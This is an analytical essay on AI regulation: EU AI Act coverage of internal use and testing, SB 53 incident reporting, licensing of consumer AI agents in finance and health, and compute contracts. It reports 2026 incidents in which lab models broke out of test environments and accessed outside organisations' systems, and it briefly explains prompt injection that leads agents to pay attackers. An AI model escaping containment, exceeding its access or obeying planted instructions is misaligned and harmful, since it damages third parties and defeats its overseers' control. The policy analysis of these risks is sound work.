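In the last channel, only the developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write software, review contracts or train the next model. There are no customers or rejected job applicants who might complain.

| Channel | Who holds duties under the AI Act | What a regulator can see without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Developer | The weights, but not who runs them |
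| API | Developer | The model's answers |
| Another firm's app | Developer for the model, app company for the app, deployer for how it uses the app | How the app behaves |
| Staff use only | Disputed | Almost nothing |

### Lawful ways round the Act

Yew and colleagues sort ways of avoiding the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the law a company escapes. A company can leave the Act's scope, use one of its exemptions, or get its product put in a category with lighter duties. They include only conduct that obeys the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves money. Most of their examples are hypotheses, supported by precedents from other fields. For instance, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that were not legally "genetically modified".

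A company could argue that the EU AI Act doesn't apply if staff abroad read its model's output and send only their own decisions to the EU. For example, a lender could run its credit-scoring model in Singapore, where staff would read each score and decide whether to lend to an applicant in Lisbon. This argument looks weak because, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, a recital extends the Act to foreign companies that intend their system's output for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. They also describe a case in which Google made a comparable argument, that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to what happened on its remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs at issue and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

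Among the Act's exemptions, the most plausible loophole is the exclusion of systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The wording does not clearly rule out commercial research, so a company could move a promising product into its research division, patent the results and publish little. It could start selling once it had discouraged competitors and could better afford to comply. The Act's duties would still apply when sales began, so the company would only have delayed them. Japan used a similar research provision in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

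A company whose software marks school exams, which is a high-risk use, might prefer the lighter category. It could release the software as a general-purpose model, mention education as one use among many, and reach the same pupils with fewer duties. But the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales material, so advertising to schools would undermine the company's position. A school that used a general-purpose system to mark exams might also become its provider in law and take on the duties, which it is poorly placed to carry out.

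### Does staff use count?

Internal use can last for months or for a model's whole life. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo cites a May 2026 report in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some of this use contributes to AI development. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google built on its Gemini models, made Google's training processes more efficient, including the training of Gemini itself.

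California's SB 53 mentions internal use by name, but the AI Act leaves it to interpretation. Pistillo's most persuasive argument that the Act covers it has three steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. The company gives it an interface, tools and access to its files, and the result is an AI system.
2. If staff in the EU use that system, the company has put it into service, because the definition includes a supplier's own use.
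3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.

The duties for models would then apply even though the company has sold nothing. The European Commission's guidelines support this interpretation, since they list some use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

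The EU AI Act may exempt models used only inside a company on two main grounds. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This second exemption is probably narrower than it seems. A model that summarises the staff newsletter would qualify, but one that screens job applicants affects their rights, and one that writes code for the company's commercial products may well be essential to those products.

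The Act's geographic scope is a bigger weakness. If a Californian company lets only its Californian staff use a model, nobody has used it in the EU. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the company might come under it by sending research results to its Dublin office. The company could avoid this by keeping the results in California until release. That would be one of the easiest ways to stay outside the Act for a developer whose researchers mostly work there already.

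Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless the company built and used the model solely for scientific research, and that it arguably does not cover testing before internal use begins. The distinction between testing and use is reasonable but may be hard to apply, because the same engineers may test a model and work with it on the same day.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At least one of the models was unreleased. Anthropic then reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google reported a similar incident involving three companies.

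These incidents exposed a difficulty with a second exclusion in the Act, for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accident does not naturally fit that definition.

The Commission reads the Act broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

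The lifecycle reading has some support. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can begin before training is complete. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also requires them to assess risks during development.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that a company is still testing. He described the Act as product legislation built around the two events. The objection is serious because a company normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. If the company releases the model later, the Commission can plausibly ask how it managed the risks during testing. But if a test goes badly, the company may abandon the model and never place it on the market. The worst incidents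 could therefore be the hardest to bring under the Act, because they give a company the most reason not to release the model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought Parliament would need to update the law if the exclusion for testing turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejected the broad reading and argued that the Act could not leave "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

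Sources also disagree about what the AI Office could do if it does have jurisdiction. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the EU market and that fines are its strongest power. Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also lists restricting access among its powers, along with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Scannell seems to be wrong about the power to restrict models, but that power is of little use when a model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested the more practical measure of limiting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

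Although the legal question is not settled, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). Virkkunen confirmed the requests in October but did not name the recipients. One topic of the requests was whether companies test their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its independent experts on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

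### The report that OpenAI did not file

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

An earlier case is less clear. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not filed a report required by the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report, so the lack of one is well established.

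It is much less certain that the law required a report. The duty covers only "serious" incidents, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. The Act's definition lists outcomes such as death, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report. The case for a report is stronger if the researchers are right, but it still depends on what harm followed.

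Whichever account is correct, the public learned of the incident from outsiders about four months after it happened. A company that judges whether its own incidents are serious also decides which ones to report to the regulator.

### Internal use under California's SB 53

SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so it avoids the European argument over which events trigger them. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer whether or not it sells the model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

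California's law therefore clearly covers internal use, but the Office of Emergency Services receives the company's own summary and has nothing like the AI Office's power to evaluate the model itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that rules of this general kind give a company an incentive to assess less if it has to report only on the assessments it carries out and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

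SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define identically. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face incident. Three of the definition's four categories did not apply because they require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

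Arnold and Llerena concluded that reporting the incident was arguably not mandatory. OpenAI's models had bypassed restrictions, but it was not clear that they had tried to hide anything. The behavior also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. That condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy, since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object to the deception condition because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until they have the information that a report would contain.

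| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed | Yes |
| What must the company send routinely? | Depends on whether the Act applies | Summaries of its own risk assessments |
| Can the regulator evaluate the model? | Yes, if the Act applies | No |
| Was the Hugging Face incident reportable? | Probably, and OpenAI told the AI Office | Arguably not |

### The case for leaving research alone

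Most research never affects anyone outside the laboratory. Developers soon discard many of the experimental models they train, and documenting each one like a product would be expensive and give regulators little useful information. According to its recitals, the AI Act is therefore meant to respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development.

Some researchers think the Act already goes too far. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act because its drafters did not take this common practice into account. A rule that treated every experiment as a product would make things worse for these academics, although they have little in common with a company testing its most powerful model.

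Testing is also how developers discover that a model is dangerous. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when the Hugging Face incident happened, and a law that made such evaluations slow or legally risky might lead to fewer of them. Regulators also have limited capacity. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported the figures. If regulators had to review every internal experiment, they would have less time for the models that millions of people use.

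These are good reasons not to require approval or full documentation before every experiment, but weaker reasons to keep regulators uninformed. The argument for leaving research alone depends on its effects staying in the laboratory, and in 2026 they repeatedly did not. Lagodinsky thinks the risk arises when the developer has the technology, not when the public gets it.

Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports on the most capable unreleased models, with confidentiality for trade secrets and a simple initial notice when something goes wrong. Periodic reports would remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. A revenue test like California's would exempt universities and small companies. The largest developers already do much of this testing, so the main new work for them would be reporting the results.

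## AI agents that advise and act for consumers

The AI laws described so far mostly regulate companies that build or modify models. A company that turns a model into an agent for consumers may also need a licence for what the agent does. Most countries license investment advice, brokerage and payment services regardless of the technology used, and medical software often needs clearance before sale. Legislators wrote these requirements for human advisers, bank websites and hospital equipment, but a general-purpose agent can trigger several of them in one conversation without being designed to.

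Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. Probably far fewer people have entrusted their savings to an agent than have set up an account.

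### Investment advice

In the UK, a company needs authorisation to carry on a regulated activity as a business. One such activity is advising an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, such as a named fund. Giving general facts about funds does not count as regulated advice. Advice on an ordinary savings account does not count either, because the rule does not cover bank deposits.

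The definition of regulated advice is wider for companies without a licence. Since 2018, a firm authorised for other business gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning one that takes account of the customer's circumstances or that it presents as suitable for that customer. This limit doesn't apply to unauthorised companies, so if one of their chatbots replies "Fund B is a better buy than Fund A", it could be giving regulated advice even if it has no information about the user. That lends some support to Fatchett, who disputes the FCA's view that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice.

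UK law excludes investment advice in newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated information services from regulation if their main purpose is not to give such advice. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might claim the same exclusion, since investment advice is not the chatbot's main purpose either, but a reply written for one user is not much like a column published to all of a newspaper's readers.

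The US has a similar exclusion. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but it excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. Christopher Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration following his convictions for offences that included taking a client's money. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion allowed him to do so because his newsletters were impersonal, were not advertisements for shares he wanted to sell, and came out on a regular schedule instead of in response to market events.

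An agent that reads a user's bank statements before answering is very different from an impersonal newsletter. A paid subscription probably also counts as compensation, even if the user bought it mainly for help with email. The developer's better argument may be constitutional, since three of the eight justices in *Lowe* thought that the Act did cover the newsletters but that banning them violated the right to free speech.

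### Arranging a deal and starting a payment

UK law separately regulates making arrangements for someone else to buy or sell an investment, if those arrangements bring about the deal. The nearest US category is the broker, who is in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others.

An agent's developer could argue that the user is dealing and the agent is only a tool, and that browser makers don't arrange deals just because their browsers fill in forms. This is convincing if the user has chosen the fund and the agent only completes the application, but much less so if the agent picks the fund, opens an account and submits the order, all on the developer's servers. If the agent can also change the user's investments at its own discretion, its role starts to look like portfolio management, which is another regulated activity.

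Open-source agents may leave a gap in regulation. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI mentions two, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. If someone runs a free agent on a laptop and it buys a fund, there may be no company carrying on the activity by way of business, and so nobody for the FCA to authorise.

The UK test for payments is more mechanical. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a company needs authorisation if its online service starts a payment, at the user's request, from an account held with another provider. Holding customers' money or running payment accounts can also require authorisation, as Buckingham Capital Consulting explains, while a business that only supplies technology to a regulated institution may not need it. The exclusion for technical suppliers expressly does not cover starting payments.

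An agent that types a saved card number into a shop's checkout page is harder to classify. The shop's payment provider processes the payment, so the agent's developer could argue that it has provided no payment service. Two agents that buy the same train ticket might therefore need different permissions if one pays by bank transfer and the other by card.

### A medical opinion

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

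- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the reasons independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A consumer agent fails the third condition because it advises the patient, but that does not make it a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges what a product is for largely by its maker's claims. A developer that sells a general assistant and tells users to consult a doctor can fairly argue that it never intended to diagnose anyone.

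Congress excluded software from the device rules on the reasoning that a professional would check it, but a consumer agent may also fall outside those rules with nobody checking it. As with the FCA and financial chatbots, whether the rules apply depends largely on how a company markets its product and little on what users do with it. Other laws still apply. Since January 2026, for example, California has barred AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional.

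The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026. It had previously held that software giving a clinician one recommendation instead of several options did not qualify for the exclusion from the device rules. Under its new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA cannot widen an exclusion that Congress wrote, so the rules still apply to this software, and the agency could later start enforcing them again.

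### Moving £20,000 into a better fund

Suppose a user has £20,000 in a savings account paying 4% a year and tells an agent to move it into a better fund. The agent might do the following.

| What the agent does | Likely UK category |
|---|---|
| Explains how funds work and what they charge | Information |
| Lists ten funds in order of their fees | Usually information |
| Recommends Fund B because the user is 35 and has no debts | Investment advice |
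| Opens an account and orders units in Fund B | Arranging a deal |
| Transfers £20,000 from the user's bank | Payment initiation |
| Switches to Fund C in March without asking | Managing investments |

An AI agent moves from giving information to giving advice when it recommends a particular fund, and from advising to acting when it places the order. The user may not notice either change, because they made only one request and received one confirmation.

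Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, summarises the FCA's November 2026 expectations as separating agents that only inform from agents that act. Acting is the clearest sign that a company needs permission, but a recommendation can be enough, because the activities that may need authorisation, as Albu reports them, include financial advice and credit broking as well as payment services.

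Memory makes the earlier steps harder to separate. If the agent remembers from a conversation last month that the user dislikes risk, it may leave the riskier funds off its list of ten. The list would then be tailored to the user even though it looks general. The FCA acknowledges that such personalised context complicates the legal questions.

### Who pays if it goes wrong

Suppose the user told the agent that the money was for a house deposit in six months, and Fund B falls 15% by then. The user loses £3,000, plus the £400 in interest that the savings account would have paid.

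If an authorised firm runs the agent, the user has a good claim because the firm recommended an unsuitable investment. If the firm refuses to pay, the user can go to the Financial Ombudsman, which would probably aim to restore the full £3,400. If the user had wanted the money in thirty years and Fund B was a sensible choice, nobody would owe anything for the fall.

If an unauthorised company runs the agent, the user might have two claims under UK financial law. One is to recover money paid under a contract with a company that carries on a regulated activity without permission. For an agent that costs £20 a month, that is £120 after six months. It does not include the £20,000, which went to the fund and not to the agent's developer.

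The other claim is against the business that sold the fund. An agreement with an authorised firm can be unenforceable if the customer made it because of something an unauthorised company said or did while carrying on a regulated activity. In *Adams v Options UK* (2021), a lorry driver moved his pension into storage units after dealing with an unauthorised Spanish broker. The Court of Appeal found that the broker had advised him and arranged the deal, and ruled that the driver could recover his money from the authorised pension company that had accepted the business. Courts can let such an agreement stand if that would be fair, but the Court of Appeal did not do so in this case.

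If that reasoning applies to agents, an investment platform that accepts orders from an unlicensed agent could have to unwind those orders, even if the platform never spoke to the agent's developer. This may be one reason for firms to take seriously the FCA's request that they work out how to recognise agents, check what consents agents have, and consider the liabilities of accepting their instructions.

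If the agent's work was not a regulated activity, the user can bring neither claim and cannot take the case to the Ombudsman. The user would have to rely on ordinary consumer law, under which a company must provide its services with reasonable care and skill, and might have to go to court and prove that the developer had been careless.

A UK payment provider generally has to refund payments that its customer did not authorise. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a user who gives an AI agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment. If the agent spends £1,000, the user can at least show that it exceeded the budget. But if it spends £90 on something useless, it is unclear whether the user, the developer, the payment provider or the shop should bear the loss.

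An attacker can plant instructions in a web page for an agent to read, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent may treat them as instructions from its user and send money to the attacker. UK banks have to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, but those rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person, and it is unclear whether they cover a payment an agent makes because of prompt injection.

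### The Mills Review

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review, is the most detailed official study of these problems. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI might change personal finance by 2030 and beyond. The review drew on 140 written submissions, focus groups, a comparison of other countries' approaches and a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers of financial services (FCA, 2026).

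About 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while 9% use a traditional adviser. One in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them, especially on debt, pensions and investments. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* puts this group at 11 million people and describes them slightly more narrowly, as likely to use AI that acts on its own within preset goals.

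People do not always act on these attitudes. More worryingly, many consumers did not realise they might have little or no formal recourse if something went wrong, and others assumed they had protections that did not exist. People who believe the Ombudsman will help them may take more risks with an agent than they otherwise would.

Mills describes five roles a person can have as AI takes over more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations and decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what it does within agreed limits. The regime that makes named senior managers accountable for a firm's conduct works well until the person becomes an approver. Problems with the regulatory perimeter begin much earlier, at the collaborator stage, because a chatbot that ranks and presents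 options can influence a decision without carrying on any regulated activity.

Mills thinks the regulatory perimeter is still broadly sound, but identifies several pressures on it. General-purpose AI tools outside the perimeter may shape people's decisions. They may also gain an advantage over regulated firms, because an unregulated chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's salary, debts and plans. Regulated firms can offer a new service called targeted support, with recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, but face restrictions on more personal help. Developers may also start to earn money from referrals, paid placement or steering users towards particular products, and so build businesses much like brokers' before there is adequate oversight.

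The review expects the mismatch to be greatest when people become observers. That is right about influence, since a few AI platforms could become most people's route to financial products, but less clearly right about the legal tests. In the example above, the agent's legal position becomes clearer as it does more, because placing orders and moving money fit long-established categories, while a tailored list of funds may not. Agents that recommend products but leave the user to make the transaction may be the hardest to classify as inside or outside the regulatory perimeter.

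Mills recommended that, within three to six months, the FCA examine general-purpose AI tools that fall outside its regulatory perimeter. The review would cover how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could follow, and how the existing tests for advice, arranging and acting by way of business apply to a conversation with a chatbot. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the rules, or leave things as they are. Mills also suggested giving the FCA new powers and wanted it to monitor how AI companies make money, because a referral fee might be the earliest sign that a chatbot is starting to act as a broker.

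Financial firms mostly welcomed the idea. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, supported a "level playing field", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members have a commercial interest in seeing chatbots regulated, though their complaint may still be valid. Jonathan Herbst, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, read the review as a question about whether the rules should evolve, not a proposal for an immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

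### What the FCA has done since July

The FCA published its follow-up in October. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA was incorporating six recommendations into existing work and planned to test how firms use AI. It also urged AI providers to be clearer about the limits of the financial guidance their chatbots give.

On 24 November the FCA issued its expectations for AI agents. According to Albu, it warned that companies cannot escape authorisation by describing themselves as technology providers, and said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. Separate guidance for consumers describes ways to keep control, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor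 practice, emphasising clear limits for agents. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) covers these examples for the insurance industry. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but has not set a date.

These steps explain the existing limits of regulation but do not change them. Mills's six-month period ends on 6 January 2027. By comparison, Muse gained its first 10 million accounts in half the shortest period Mills allowed for the work.

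### The case that existing law is enough

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the UK's regulators for competition, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026, the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that one shopping assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators.

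There are good reasons to rely on existing law. An activity-based test does not need updating whenever the technology changes. For example, arranging an investment deal without permission is illegal whether a person or a program fills in the form. Respondents to the Mills Review wanted to know how the current system applied, and did not ask for a new one. A new statute might also be out of date before it took effect. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA warned that legislation "will never keep up" with technology.

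The law applies to AI agents, but it does not cover everything they do. If a chatbot gives poor pension advice, regulators can enforce data protection law against its developer, but that will not give the user access to the Ombudsman.

The approach also depends on companies telling regulators what they are about to launch. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. It complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, connects the letter to products such as Muse. He also asks how agents should deal with public services on a citizen's behalf, which is outside these regulators' main concerns. He knows of no senior figure in government who has published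 a position on this.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in 2024 that there was no AI exemption from existing law. That year the agency accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

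This broad power leaves few gaps because it covers companies that do not fit a category such as "adviser" or "broker". But it does not require a licence before launch, so the agency usually acts after people have relied on the product. Its use also depends heavily on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled an order it had made against Rytr, an AI writing service, in the same 2024 campaign, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

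### Writing a law for agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill that takes the opposite approach and regulates AI agents as a category. The *AI AGENT Act* would give agents a duty of loyalty to their users and let them use personal data only where strictly necessary. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly restrict any that betrayed consumers' trust. Large online platforms would have to give agents secure access, and users could switch between agents. Congress has not enacted the bill.

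A duty of loyalty would cover advice that financial licensing does not. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission. Recommending hotels requires no financial licence, so the conflict-of-interest rules for investment advisers do not apply. The bill would require the agent to act in the user's interest whether it was recommending a hotel or an investment.

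The access rules are meant to help small companies compete with the largest platforms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that platforms that already control what people see could use agents to control what people do, but says independent agents might help people resist those platforms.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that the draft does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. Even if Congress passed it, the user whose budget was misspent would still not know whom to claim from.

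A rule written specifically for AI agents needs a definition of an agent, while the licensing tests do not need one. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act treats agents like any other AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several smaller agents. That excludes a single agent with a bank login, even though such an agent can do a lot of harm.

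Osmond and Jego argue that most of the frameworks wrongly focus on the model itself. They would rather regulators looked at the instructions, permissions and software around it. An older model can move a consumer's money if a developer connects it to a payment system and lets it run in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, whereas a very advanced model that only writes text cannot.

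The paper overstates its criticism that the AI Act wrongly assumes developers can foresee what an agent will do. It argues that an agent's individual steps are unpredictable, but it also says that the agent can act only within its instructions and the tools it has. A developer may not be able to predict which fund an agent will buy, but it knows whether it has given the agent the ability to buy funds. Permissions are therefore a promising basis for regulation, and a supervisor could check them before launch.

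Warner's definition has a different weakness. It covers systems that make decisions "with minimal human oversight", but as Stanford HAI notes, developers can design agents to pause for approval before every action or to carry out whole tasks unsupervised. A developer could add a confirmation button and argue that its product was no longer an agent, just as a "human veneer" might take a system outside the AI Act. Many users would press the button without reading what they were approving. The button would matter less under the UK test for arranging, because the agent would still have chosen the fund, filled in the form and brought about the deal.

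## Contracts for computing power under derivatives and export law

AI agents run on bought or rented chips, and AI developers commit to much of that capacity years ahead. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

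A contract to rent the best chips can fall outside both US futures law and US export law, even though both laws regulate its subject matter. Futures law covers nearly every commodity, and the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes computing power, or "compute", as a scarce commodity. Export law restricts sales of the best chips.

### Forwards, futures and swaps

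Futures law excludes forwards, which are ordinary sales with later delivery, such as a steelworks' order for coal to arrive next March. When Congress brought swaps under regulation in 2010, it also excluded such sales of physical commodities from the definition of a swap if the parties intend delivery.

A future is mainly used to take on or shed price risk, and it generally has to trade on a regulated exchange. The definition of a swap is broad and covers most private contracts that pay cash based on a price or index, as well as most options on commodities.

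Nobody has to report a forward contract to the CFTC or post margin on it. The CFTC can still punish fraud and manipulation in sales of the commodity itself, which gives it more authority than it had over swaps after 2000. But it receives no routine information that would help it find such misconduct.

Computing power fits these categories awkwardly because unused chip time cannot be stored. The CFTC points out that electricity cannot be stored either, and power companies have long sold it through forwards. A reservation of chips also resembles an equipment lease, and in 2012 the CFTC and the SEC said that ordinary commercial leases are generally not swaps. A reservation that the customer intends to use therefore probably escapes regulation, whether it is treated as a forward or a lease.

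### The right to take more or less

Few customers know exactly how much computing they will need in two years, so a contract may let the buyer vary the quantity. That right is an option, and an option on a commodity is normally a swap. The CFTC and the SEC treat a contract with such a right as a forward if it passes a test with seven conditions, which they last revised in 2015:

- The option does not undermine the contract's overall nature as a forward.
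- Delivery is still its main feature.
- Nobody can detach the option and sell it separately.
- The seller intends to deliver the extra quantity if the buyer asks for it.
- The buyer intends to take delivery of whatever it asks for.
- Both are commercial parties.
- The option is mainly there to deal with physical or regulatory factors that affect supply or demand.

Suppose an AI company reserves 1,000 chips at $5 per chip per hour and may add 200 more at the same price. If it wants the extra chips in case its app becomes popular, the contract probably passes. If it plans to take them only when the market price rises above $5, and then rent them out, the last condition is a problem. At a market price of $7, renting out those 200 chips would earn a profit of about $3.5 million a year.

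A contract for computing power that isn't excluded from the legal definition of a swap may still qualify for the CFTC's "trade option" exemption, which relieves commercial parties of most swap rules if they would take delivery of the computing power. Because this is an exemption, the CFTC keeps its powers against fraud and manipulation and can change the exemption's conditions.

### Three contracts at $5 an hour

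The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and their use is usually sold by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. A company that needs 1,000 GPUs for a year needs 8.76 million GPU-hours, which cost $43.8 million at $5 each. It could protect itself against a price increase in several ways.

A buyer could reserve GPUs and pay whether or not it uses them. This arrangement is the clearest case of a forward or a lease.

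The company could reserve the hours under a contract that allows resale. If the market price rises to $6 and the company resells half its hours, it makes $4.38 million. Resale does not by itself turn the reservation into a futures contract. After the Brent oil case, the CFTC accepted that companies could cancel out deliveries among themselves and still be dealing in forwards, and in 2012 it extended this approach to other physical commodities. But the approach is meant for companies that regularly make or take delivery in the course of their business. A trading firm that has no data centre or software to run, and buys hours on standard terms only to resell them, would have a much weaker claim that its contracts are forwards.

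The company could instead rent GPUs at the market price at the time and sign a separate contract that pays cash according to an index of rental prices. If the index averages $6, the other side pays the company $8.76 million, and if it averages $4, the company pays the other side the same amount. Either way, its computing costs $43.8 million, the same as with the reservation. Nobody delivers anything under the cash contract, so it cannot be a forward. It is a swap if the parties sign it privately and normally a future if they trade it on an exchange.

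| Contract | Likely category | Does the CFTC get reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved hours for the company's own use | Forward or lease | No |
| Reserved hours that the company may resell | Forward, if the parties really supply or use computing | No |
| Private cash payment tied to an index | Swap | Yes |
| The same payment traded on an exchange | Future | Yes |

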